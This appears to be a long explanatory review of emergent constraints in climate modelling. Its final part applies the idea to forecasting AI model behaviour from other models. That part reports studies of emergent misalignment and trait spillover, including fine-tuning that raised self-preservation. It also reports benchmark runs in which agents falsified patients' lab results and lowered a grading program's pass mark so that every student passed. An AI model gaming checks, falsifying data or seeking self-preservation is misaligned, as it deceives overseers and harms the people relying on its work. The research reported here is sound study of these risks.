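Researchers can build more testing into the method itself instead of waiting years for another generation of models. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, argue for the machine-learning standard, where a relationship counts only if it predicts data not used to fit it. They recommend controlling-factor analysis, and their main example is a 2021 study of clouds by Ceppi and Nowack.

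Ceppi and Nowack started with monthly data from the recent past. For each place on the globe, they fitted an equation that predicts how clouds affect the flow of energy there from conditions in the surrounding region:

change in cloud effect = θ₁ × change in factor 1 + θ₂ × change in factor 2 + …

The factors were surface temperature and a measure of how strongly the air resists vertical mixing, each at many points in the region. Ceppi and Nowack fitted the sensitivities, θ, separately for each climate model, using only simulations of the past. They then combined these sensitivities with the factors from the same model's quadrupled-CO₂ run to predict the cloud feedback, and compared the prediction with the feedback the model had simulated. Across 52 models, the correlation between predicted and simulated feedback was 0.87.

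Finally, Ceppi and Nowack replaced each model's θ values with ones learned from observations, while keeping the model's own future changes in temperature and stability. Combining four sets of observed values with 52 models gave 208 estimates of the real feedback. They widened their range to allow for the prediction errors found in the models.

An ordinary emergent constraint uses the models' future responses to fit its line, and has only one point per model. Here the fitting didn't use the future responses, so they could be used to test the result, and each model supplied many months of data. This makes a chance result much less likely.

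The method still depends on climate models in two ways, both of which Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge. A process missing from all the models would not show up as a prediction error, and observations correct only the θ values, not the future changes in the factors. The second limit is serious for clouds, because the most important factor is the pattern of surface temperature, and most models have simulated the wrong pattern in the tropical Pacific over recent decades. If their projections of that pattern are also wrong, even an accurate equation would give the wrong answer.

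Warming also pushes the factors outside the range of past data, where a straight-line equation may fail. In a similar study of water vapour in the stratosphere, the equation increasingly underestimated large changes until Nowack and others predicted the logarithm of the water vapour instead. The logarithm made physical sense because the amount of vapour that air can hold grows roughly exponentially with temperature, but other problems may not have a similar solution.

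Researchers must also still choose the factors. Ceppi and Nowack considered five but used only two in the final constraint, and such choices could favour the models already available. Their tests left out years and future simulations, but not whole models. Applying the finished method to CMIP7 models with the same factors would be a stricter check.

Nowack and Watson-Parris would also like to hold back part of the temperature record from the climate models themselves. Modelling groups could agree to tune only to data up to, say, 2005, leaving about two decades for evaluation. Such a rule could prevent deliberate tuning to those later years, but modellers would still know how much the world had warmed since 2005 when deciding whether a new model was good enough to release.

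## Shared errors, changed conditions and weighting by observed warming

A constraint can hold in a new generation of models and still be wrong, because most new models are built partly from the code and ideas of old ones. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models only by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. Models from the same institution fell close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that shared an atmosphere component. In the sequel, *Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), Knutti, Masson and Gettelman found that the CMIP5 models matched observations better than earlier ones and that the poorest models had disappeared. But most of the new models were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some also contained code exchanged with other modelling groups.

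In *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the ancestry of climate models through their code. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, they covered 167 models, 114 of which belong to CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. The models fall into 12 main families based on their atmospheric physics, and models in the same family often have similar sensitivities. Weighting the models by family or code removed part of the difference in sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6. Some of the rise in average ECS may therefore be due to changes in how many models each family supplied.

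### Counting independent models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how much independent information 24 CMIP3 models contain. They mapped each model's errors in 35 climate quantities, such as rainfall and cloud cover, and compared the maps. If the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation r, one of their two formulas simplifies to

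effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1) × r²)

where M is the actual number of models. With unrelated errors, 24 models count as 24. With identical errors they count as one, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 3.6.

The real correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the effective number by this method was between three and four. Pennell and Reichler repeated the calculation after removing from each map the part that resembled the models' average error. The 24 models then contained as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent ones, depending on the method. A 25th model would have added only 1 to 1.5% to that information, whereas a fully independent one would have added about 4%.

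The effective number of independent models depends on what they are being used for. Caldwell and colleagues found that 28 CMIP5 models behaved like about 24 independent ones in their search for correlations with ECS, but that result doesn't show whether the models make the same errors in rainfall. Annan (2017) complains that climate scientists often mention independence but have rarely defined it.

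For emergent constraints, a smaller effective number of models makes strong correlations more likely to arise by chance. A correlation of 0.6 or stronger would appear by chance about 0.2% of the time with 24 independent models, but 12% of the time with eight.

RealClimate notes that the mean of all the models usually matches observations better than any single model does. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but errors common to all of them remain, so models may agree only because they share an error.

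### A correlation created by a shared simplification

Besides shrinking the sample, common code can create an emergent relationship that doesn't exist in the real world. In *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues (2021) point to perturbed-parameter ensembles, where X and Y are correlated almost automatically if both depend on the few parameters that vary. Piani and others (2005) found such relationships in a very large ensemble, but these later failed to predict the sensitivity of CMIP models. A multi-model ensemble is in effect a perturbed-parameter ensemble too if all its models use much the same formula with different numbers.

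Sanderson and colleagues demonstrate the danger with two very simple climate models. One treats the ocean as a single layer:

C dT/dt = F + λT

The other adds a deep ocean with temperature T₀, which slowly takes up heat from the surface:

C dT/dt = F + λT − κ(T − T₀)

They ran 50 versions of each. Forcing rose steadily for 140 years, until it matched a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and then stayed constant for another 140. Both sets of models covered a similar range of warming by year 140.

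In the single-layer models, the warming at year 70 predicted the warming at year 280 very well, and λ predicted it almost perfectly. Both relationships were much weaker in the models with a deep ocean. Ψ, the measure of temperature fluctuations that Cox and colleagues used to constrain ECS, was also a strong predictor in the single-layer models, but it had little or no correlation with the warming at year 280 in those with a deep ocean.

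While the deep ocean is still cold, the warming is roughly F/(κ − λ), but the eventual warming is −F/λ. If one planet has λ = −1.5 and κ = 0.5, and another has λ = −0.8 and κ = 1.2, a forcing of 4 watts per square metre warms both by 2.0°C at first. The first planet eventually warms by 2.7°C and the second by 5.0°C. Without a deep ocean, κ is zero and the two formulas are identical, so early warming can be used to predict the final warming. A researcher who had only single-layer models would find a strong correlation and a plausible mechanism, and would make a precise but wrong prediction for a planet with a deep ocean.

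The constraint on carbon losses from tropical land may have a similar problem. Many CMIP5 models use similar formulas for how quickly soil releases carbon as it warms. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth accounts for most of the soil carbon in these models, but it fails to reproduce the amounts measured in real soils. The constraint may therefore amount to calibrating one oversimplified formula. More detailed models, with microbes and several soil layers, suggest the true range of outcomes could be wider. Soil matters less to the overall response in CMIP6, so Sanderson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with those models.

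Constraints that extend an existing trend are less vulnerable. For example, models that overestimate today's atmospheric carbon dioxide, given past emissions, tend to overestimate it later in the century too. It hardly matters which process is wrong, as long as it causes the same sort of error in both periods. Constraints that use the response to one kind of forcing to predict the response to another depend more heavily on the models' structure.

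Sanderson and colleagues admit that critics could raise this objection to any constraint, because they can always imagine a more complete model. The objection is much stronger when critics can name what is missing, as they can with soil, and weaker for the snow constraint, whose simple mechanism researchers have checked in detail.

A strong correlation may therefore mean that X really governs Y, or that the models are too alike. Testing the correlation on a new ensemble can expose a coincidence, but not a simplification that the new models have inherited. Sanderson and colleagues would rather use emergent relationships to decide which processes modellers should examine than to narrow a projection directly. They also value constraints that contradict each other, because a contradiction between two statistically sound constraints is rare numerical evidence of an error in the models' structure.

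### Relationships that stop holding

Even a relationship that is correct today may not last. In 2019 Chad Thackeray and Alex Hall proposed a counterpart of the snow constraint for Arctic sea ice. Across CMIP5 models, the strength of the albedo feedback during the spring and summer melt was correlated with its strength under future warming. *Comparing seasonal cycle and trend-based emergent constraints* (Thackeray and Hall, 2024) presents this constraint as a way to narrow the models' disagreement about the middle of this century, but the relationship no longer holds once summers are free of ice.

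An invented example shows why. Suppose that summer ice in model A loses 10% of its original area for each degree of Arctic warming, while in model B it loses 20%:

| Arctic warming (°C) | Average loss per degree, model A | Average loss per degree, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 10% | 17% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |

Model B has no summer ice left after 5°C of warming, so its average loss per degree falls from then on. By 10°C both models have lost all their summer ice and the averages are equal. Today's seasonal melt would still distinguish the two models correctly, but it would no longer predict their feedback.

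Thackeray and Hall chose the seasonal measure because it resembled the one for snow, and they acknowledge that another seasonal measure, or the long-term trend, might work better. But any measure taken while there is still summer ice has the same limit. A nitrogen shortage could similarly end a constraint on the carbon cycle if nitrogen is plentiful enough now but restricts plant growth later. At least some models simulate the change in sea ice, so researchers can see the relationship fail. If all the models lacked the process that causes a change, the relationship would appear to hold indefinitely.

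### Predicting future warming from recent warming

The emergent constraints with the most influence on official projections use the warming of recent decades. Models that have warmed faster since the 1970s tend to have a higher TCR and ECS, so the observed rate should indicate the real values. Jiménez-de-la-Cuesta and Mauritsen published such a constraint in 2019, and groups led by Nijsse and by Tokarska published others in 2020. Their analyses start in the 1970s or later because global aerosol forcing has changed relatively little since then, so aerosol cooling is less able to mask a high sensitivity.

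*Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. The best estimates of TCR were 1.6 to 1.7°C, with 90% ranges that all lay between 1.0 and 2.3°C. The best estimates of ECS were 2.6 to 2.8°C, with 90% ranges between 1.5 and 4.1°C. Armour and colleagues repeated the exercise with 59 models from CMIP5 and CMIP6. Using the observed warming of 0.18°C a decade between 1981 and 2014, they obtained similar values, a TCR of 1.6°C and an ECS of 2.7°C.

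This constraint looks relatively safe because it extends a trend, has a clear physical basis and appears in two generations of models. But Sanderson and colleagues advised caution about using the CMIP6 relationship to rule out high values of TCR, because the relationship was weaker and noisier in CMIP5.

Tuning is one threat to this method, because modellers who tune to recent warming remove the disagreement between models that the method needs. Tuning also worsens regression dilution. If it cut the real spread between models from twice the size of the random error to the same size as the error, the fitted slope would drop from 80% to 50% of its true value, and the estimate would move towards the model average.

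Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, but they also found a correlation of 0.87 between TCR and warming from 1981 to 2024 across CMIP6 models. Despite tuning, the models evidently still differ enough in their recent warming for the method to work. That may change in later generations of models if more groups start tuning to those decades.

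### The pattern effect

The more serious threat is that the ocean has not warmed where the models simulate warming. The eastern tropical Pacific has cooled since about 1980, and so has the Southern Ocean.

The location of warming matters because it affects clouds. Warming in the western Pacific heats the air high above the tropics, which favours low cloud elsewhere and helps the planet shed energy. Warming in the eastern Pacific or the Southern Ocean thins the low cloud there and lets in more sunlight. Climate scientists call this dependence of feedback on location the pattern effect, and it is also why estimates of ECS from the ice age need a correction. Because of this effect, the "effective" sensitivity of recent decades (−F2x/λ, with λ measured over those decades alone) can be well below the ECS.

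Armour and colleagues measured the difference in eight models. In ordinary simulations, where each model calculated its own ocean temperatures, the effective sensitivity for 1981–2014 was nearly the same as the ECS. In simulations where the same atmosphere models ran over observed sea temperatures, the average effective sensitivity was 2.1°C, close to an estimate of 2.0°C from satellite and temperature data. Between the two sets of simulations, the effective sensitivity hardly changed in the three models with a low ECS but fell substantially in the other five.

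The usual formula shows what this does to the rate of warming:

warming per decade = growth in forcing per decade / (κ − λ)

Suppose, in round numbers, that forcing grows by 0.5 watts per square metre a decade, κ is 0.8 and F2x is 4. A model with an ECS of 5°C has a λ of −0.8 and warms by 0.31°C a decade. One with an ECS of 2.5°C has a λ of −1.6 and warms by 0.21°C. If the observed ocean pattern gives both models an effective sensitivity of 2°C, λ is −2 in both and both warm by 0.18°C a decade, so the rate of warming can't be used to determine which ECS is right.

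The eight real models behaved similarly. Armour and colleagues estimated that the observed pattern would have slowed their warming by an average of 0.05 to 0.09°C a decade, depending on the method, and by more in the sensitive models. All eight would then have warmed at close to the observed rate, and their warming rates would have had little remaining correlation with ECS. Armour and colleagues also used two sets of simulations from one full model in which the ocean pattern had been brought closer to reality. One set did this by steering the winds around Antarctica, and the other by adding meltwater from the ice sheet. Both reduced the effective sensitivity and slowed global warming.

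The models themselves simulate a weak pattern effect. *Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity and Transient Climate Response biased low in historical simulations* reports that, in eight CMIP6 models, estimates from the simulated historical energy budget were 12% too low for both sensitivity and TCR. The observed warming pattern gave even lower estimates of sensitivity.

This shows that a high ECS is compatible with the warming observed up to 2014, not that the Earth's ECS is high. Armour and colleagues think the published constraints may still provide useful lower limits. Their correction also relies on eight atmosphere models to estimate how ocean temperatures affect clouds.

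Future warming depends on why the pattern arose. If it was a natural fluctuation, it will probably reverse, and the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean will catch up with the warming elsewhere. *Greater committed warming after accounting for the pattern effect* estimates that today's forcing would eventually cause more than 2°C of warming with the pattern effect included, compared with 1.31°C without it. If human influence caused the pattern and the models fail to simulate that response, the pattern could last longer, and the lower effective sensitivity would persist for some time.

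### How the assessments treated the models

Pennell and Reichler note that the IPCC based most of the projections in its 2007 report on simple averages over the models. Treating every model as equally plausible is known as "model democracy", a term that Williamson and colleagues use in their review. This approach became hard to defend with CMIP6 because so many of the new models were unusually sensitive. In its 2021 report the IPCC therefore narrowed the models' range of future global warming to fit its own assessment of ECS and TCR, partly with simple two-layer energy-balance models.

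According to Armour and colleagues, constraints from observed warming were the IPCC's strongest evidence against high values of both ECS and TCR. The IPCC knew of the problem with the pattern and judged these constraints more likely than not to be biased low, but it could not correct for the bias because nobody had measured it.

The World Climate Research Programme's 2020 assessment, led by Steven Sherwood, gave emergent constraints on ECS little weight and used none based on recent warming. It combined several kinds of evidence in a formal Bayesian calculation, in which the strongest evidence against a high ECS came from ancient climates and studies of individual feedbacks. Even so, its very likely range was also about 2 to 5°C, so the IPCC's upper limit on ECS has support that does not depend on recent warming. The upper limit of the very likely range for TCR, 2.4°C, relied more on the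 disputed constraints and is less secure.

Weighting every model equally again would not solve the problem. The model families with the most versions would count the most, and CESM2 would count as much as any other model despite its implausible simulation of the ice age. The IPCC had good reason to reject the raw spread, even if one of its main reasons for preferring lower values has since become much weaker.

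### New evidence from the Earth's energy imbalance

The Earth's energy imbalance, the R in the energy balance equation, has been growing. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite measurements for 2001 to 2023 with CMIP6 models. The trend in the total imbalance had no clear relationship to ECS, but the trends in its two parts, absorbed sunlight and emitted heat, did. As the planet warms, it absorbs more sunlight because there is less snow and ice, more water vapour and, in several models, less reflection from clouds. It also emits more heat. Both changes are weak in models with a low ECS and often strong in models with a high ECS, but they largely offset each other in the total.

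The satellites show a strong increase in both. Every model with an ECS of 2.93°C or less fell outside the measured range. An ECS of 2.5°C would fit only if the models underestimate the recent warming effect of cleaner air by at least half. Myhre and colleagues consider a value that low unlikely. They found no comparable upper limit, because models with an ECS of 4°C or more varied widely.

But satellites show a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any CMIP6 model does. All the models may therefore share an error in the quantity used to test them. The sensitive models come closest to the measurements, but possibly for the wrong reason.

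Gyuleva and colleagues turned the same split between sunlight and heat into a constraint on TCR, and compared it with one based on temperature:

| Observed trend | Best estimate of TCR (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1981–2024 | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
| Sunlight and heat, 2001–2024 | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |

Each best estimate lies outside the other's range, and no model matched both trends. To find out how much of the conflict came from internal variability, Gyuleva and colleagues trained a statistical model to recognise natural fluctuations from maps of surface temperature, then subtracted those fluctuations. They concluded that earlier constraints based on data up to 2014 had put TCR about 0.3°C too low, partly because natural variability had slowed warming in that period and partly because the newer data show faster warming. With the fluctuations removed, temperatures from 2001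 to 2024 alone gave a TCR of 2.0°C, which reduced but did not eliminate the conflict.

Gyuleva and colleagues propose a new very likely range of 1.9 to 2.6°C, which excludes the IPCC's central estimate of 1.8°C. They took the lower limit from the values on which the two kinds of constraint overlap, and the upper limit from the temperature trend since 2001. The range is probably too precise, because it is narrower than either range in the table, and a conflict between two constraints should normally increase uncertainty. No model can match both trends, which also suggests a structural error, and Gyuleva and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the models share no strong structural error.

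The direction of the revision is more convincing than its size. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and, like Hausfather, puts its current rate at 0.27°C a decade. However, Gyuleva and colleagues' data end with the exceptional warmth of 2023 and 2024. The models' forcings after 2014 also come from a scenario, whose regional aerosols may differ from the real ones. The updated forcings in the CMIP7 simulations should help show how much of the conflict comes from that difference.

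## Predicting an AI model's propensities from other AI models

An emergent constraint requires an ensemble of models, a quantity X that scientists can measure today, and a response Y that nobody has yet observed. For AI, the ensemble is the set of existing models. X could be how often each model flatters the user in a fixed set of test conversations, and Y could be how often it does so over months of real use. If X and Y are correlated across the existing models, a developer could measure X in a new model and estimate Y before releasing it.

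| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Climate models from different groups | AI models that already exist |
| X | Drop in snow albedo per degree in spring | How often a behaviour occurs in tests |
| Y | The same drop under global warming | How often a behaviour occurs in conditions not yet seen |
| Subject of the estimate | The real Earth | A new AI model |

The comparison with emergent constraints is inferred from how the methods work, since the AI researchers whose methods come closest do not use the term. AI researchers have an advantage because a new AI model is the same kind of thing as the old ones. The Earth is not a climate model, so it may lie further from the line fitted to the models than the models lie from one another. AI researchers also have a disadvantage, because developers keep changing how they train models, while the Earth's physics stays the same.

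The parallel with climate is close if the new model already exists, because the developer can measure X. If nobody has trained it yet, the developer knows only the plan, such as the model's size and training data. The developer then has to extrapolate a trend from older models to one that is usually larger than any of them, with no measurement of X to correct the prediction. Fine-tuning falls in between, because the starting model and the new training data exist but the finished model does not.

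### Observational scaling laws

Researchers first tried this approach on capabilities. A scaling law relates a model's performance to its size or to the amount of calculation used to train it (its compute). Researchers usually find one by training several models of different sizes from one family, meaning models with the same basic design and training recipe. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used public models from many families, so they did not have to train any themselves.

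They collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation, and the first of them nearly 80%. If S stands for these combined scores, C for compute and P for the share of answers a model gets right on some other task, their hypothesis is roughly

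S = θ log C + ν

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + βS

The values of θ and ν differ between families, since some families get more capability from the same compute. The second equation is the counterpart of an emergent relationship because α and β are the same for every family.

The logistic curve also explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. As α + βS rises from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, P goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Anyone who tests only a few models may see a jump from failure to success, although the underlying change is smooth.

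Ruan and colleagues fitted the relationship to 47 models trained with little compute and tested it on 30 trained with more. It predicted the stronger models' performance well, even on tasks that other researchers had thought unpredictable. Predictions from compute alone were much worse because they ignored the differences between model families. Because the method needs only test scores, it also worked for GPT-4, whose training compute is not public. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in advance, in May 2024, and by September they had successfully tested them on 20 newer models, which is a cleaner test than most emergent constraints in climate science have passed.

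In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) questions what S measures. Construct validity is how well a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure. Using a larger collection of models and 19 reasoning tasks, Kearns found that the first combined score always accounted for at least 73% of the variation, and argues that this score mostly stands for the model's size. Kearns proposes an alternative that treats size as a separate input and allows for errors in the tests.

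To compare the two, Kearns left out one task at a time and predicted how the best fifth of the models would do on it. The alternative had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average error was 1.16, compared with the other method's 1.47. The difference is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56, so the combined scores evidently contain much more than size. Still, the criticism matters for propensities. Larger models are generally more capable, so a stand-in for size can predict capabilities quite well, but larger models are not generally better or worse behaved.

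### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely. Betley and others found that models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment, a name unrelated to emergent constraints. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects can be predicted before training.

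Each of their more than 5,000 questions names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, a type of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, but not every combination. Ten of the datasets each contain one kind of bad behaviour, such as business advice that praises foolish plans. Six contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real collections of training data, and in most of them bad examples make up 10, 25 or 50% of the total.

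To find out which failures emerged, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models and tested them before and after. For each failure mode, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad answer out of four, and had the model answer each question 20 times. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause in the same model.

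They fitted the forecasting method without the five strongest models and nine of the datasets, which they held out for the final test. Each of the test's 426 questions paired a held-out model with a held-out dataset. The failure emerged in 95 of them.

The main measure of success was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

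| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Combined method | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers as the combined method | 0.785 |
| Leading language models, shown how weaker models had behaved | 0.72–0.76 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Leading language models, without such help | 0.48–0.65 |
| The model itself, before its fine-tuning | 0.448 |

The combined method starts with a language model that searches the dataset and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second language model reads the report and scores how consistently the data push towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

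- how often the failure mode emerged in the weaker models
- the dataset's score for that failure mode
- the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
- how often the model already chose the bad answers before fine-tuning

The third number is useful because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes several. A dataset's highest score correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures it caused.

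An AUROC of 0.80 means that the method ranked about 25,000 of the 31,000 possible pairs correctly. Its probabilities were less impressive. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome was 0.134, about 23% lower than the 0.173 from always forecasting 22%, the actual frequency.

The combined method beat forecasters that could see how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same dataset. But the method's first number also comes from other models, and without it the AUROC fell to 0.66, so the comparison does not clearly show that reading the training data works better than looking at other models. The rival forecasters were language models reading the weaker models' results from a table, which may not be the best way to use such results. Even so, the table raised their scores from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model in it.

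The method uses little information about the model it is forecasting. Only the fourth number depends on that model, and on its own it has an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance. This number is the closest counterpart of X, something measured in the new model itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. This resembles predicting warming from the forcing alone and assuming that every planet has much the same sensitivity. But AI models' sensitivity seems to vary a lot. In the training cases, the combination of model and dataset accounted for up to 40% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 33% for the dataset alone.

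A multiple-choice answer is also only a proxy for behaviour. A model that picks the flattering answer from a list may not flatter users in a long conversation, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues faced this limitation when they used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset. Judged by multiple-choice answers, the cleaned data did less harm than the original in all four models they tried, but on GPT-4.1 deleting the same number of examples at random worked even better.

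Chen and colleagues then had another AI model hold 1,500 conversations, each up to 30 turns long, with every version of GPT-4.1. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more worrying, the version trained on cleaned data scored 2.91 and the version trained on all the data scored 2.95, a difference well within the margin of error. They suggest that future forecasts should try to predict the results of such conversations or of deployment simulation, which tests a model under conditions resembling real use.

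### Training one trait and shifting others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whether one model's behaviour can predict another's. They chose 24 traits, including honesty, cooperation, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience. They strengthened one trait at a time in a model, then measured how much the other 23 changed, an effect they call spillover. Another AI model scored each trait from answers to at least 100 open-ended questions.

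They used four methods to strengthen a trait. Two change only the prompt, either by instructing the model to show the trait or by giving it eight examples. The third fine-tunes the model on 50 examples. The fourth, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, has the model produce its own answers and rewards those that show more of the trait.

Some of the spillover was unwelcome. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models in the study more willing to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased their self-preservation.

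Hunter and colleagues used rank correlation to compare ways of predicting the spillover from fine-tuning. Rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Instructions to the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
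| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

These altered models are the counterpart of a perturbed-parameter ensemble. Researchers know exactly what they changed, but the relationships they find may not hold elsewhere. Here the relationships held fairly well in other models, but less well under another training method. A developer who fine-tunes test versions to learn which traits change together could therefore be misled about a model that acquires its traits through reinforcement learning.

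Deliberately altered models may also be unrepresentative. Hunter and colleagues cite a warning that very narrowly fine-tuned models can be poor stand-ins for models with more general training. With fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B was also only weakly related to the effect of B on A, with a rank correlation of 0.18. A correlation between honesty and caution across many models would not show what happens if someone trains for caution.

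The figure of 0.71 needs some qualification because two of the three models are closely related. Qwen3.5-9B is a later version of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and only Nemotron-3-Super-120B comes from a different family. All three also learned from the same examples, and an example written to show one trait usually contains signs of several others, so part of the agreement may come from the data.

Much of the spillover also has little to do with the chosen trait. Almost any fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base version, as if undoing some of the later training. That is why the average effect of training on other traits predicts as well as it does. Hunter and colleagues did each training run only once, so they could not measure how much of the spillover was chance.

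### Larger models that behave better, and worse

Size is the most obvious basis for predicting how a model that has not yet been trained will behave. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models can misbehave either more or less than smaller ones. The researchers gave 12 models 40 tasks in which the easiest way to reach a target was to break a rule, and worded each task in two ways. In one task, a model has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Four AI judges decided which runs counted as misconduct, and the rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

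Two of the families included a smaller and a larger model:

| Family | Misconduct, smaller model | Misconduct, larger model | Runs where only the larger misbehaved | Runs where only the smaller misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

The transcripts suggest that this happened because greater capability helped the larger gpt-oss model find a way to cheat and helped the larger Qwen model see why it should not. In a task about grading students, the smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program and reported the true pass rate of 71%. The larger one read the program's code, discovered that it could change the pass mark, and lowered it until everyone passed. In a medical task with a cost limit, the smaller Qwen model left out a scan to stay within budget, while the larger one realised that the patient might need surgery and ordered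 the scan anyway.

With so few tasks, the contrast is less certain than it looks. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, so the increase in gpt-oss could easily be due to chance. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Both figures treat the two wordings of a task as independent, which they are not. The larger Qwen model is also proprietary and may differ from the smaller one in more than size.

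Comparing successive versions of a model gives better evidence that misconduct can increase. Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the misconduct rate had risen in four and fallen in five. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

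A single relationship fitted to model families with opposite trends can be wrong about all of them. The two smaller models in the table have an average misconduct rate of 36.3%, and the two larger ones 32.5%. A line through these averages shows misconduct falling slightly with size, which matches neither family. Each family may need its own β, in the notation of Ruan and colleagues, and in that case data from older families would be of little use for predicting a new one.

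This rules out size as a general predictor, but another choice of X could still work. The combined score S has three parts, and a larger model in one family may gain mainly in programming while a larger model in another gains mainly in reasoning. If misconduct depends on the mixture, it could follow the same equation in both families yet rise with size in one and fall in the other. Two families are too few to tell whether it does. S is unlikely to distinguish the families if it is mainly a proxy for size, as Kearns argues.

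The direction of a trend can also depend on the behaviour. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) collected published trends and found that some were for the better and others for the worse, often within the same category of risk. In one family of models that interpret images, the larger model relied much less on shortcuts from a question's wording (down from 27.5% to 4.7%) but was more sycophantic about what it saw (up from 72.4% to 95.3%).

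Question difficulty also matters. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Erratic behaviour is harder to use as an X because a short test measures it poorly, which worsens regression dilution.

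### Extrapolating to a model nobody has trained

Even where a trend has a steady direction, small models can give the wrong slope. Canale considers the effort needed to keep a given risk below a fixed level, and supposes that for each risk it grows as a power of model size N. The total effort is then a sum of powers. An invented example with two risks is

effort = 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5

where N is size relative to the smallest model. The second risk hardly matters at first. Between N = 1 and N = 10 the total rises from 101 to 348, which looks like a single power law with an exponent of 0.54. Extending that law to N = 1,000 gives about 4,100. The true value is about 34,800, more than eight times as high, because the second risk has taken over. Canale proves that with any sum of this kind, the exponent can only stay the same or rise with size, so small models never overstate it.

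Canale also measured some exponents in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, following a preregistered plan. The effort needed to correct false answers barely changed with size, with an exponent of −0.05. The exponent for the models' stated risky attitudes was 0.48, though the slope approached 1 among the larger models, as the theory predicts. The data on sycophancy were too uncertain to classify. These results come from one model family (with a partial check on a second) and from questions with two possible answers, so they provide little evidence about other developers' models.

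Climate projections extrapolate too, but within physical limits that have no counterpart here.

### Few models, many relatives

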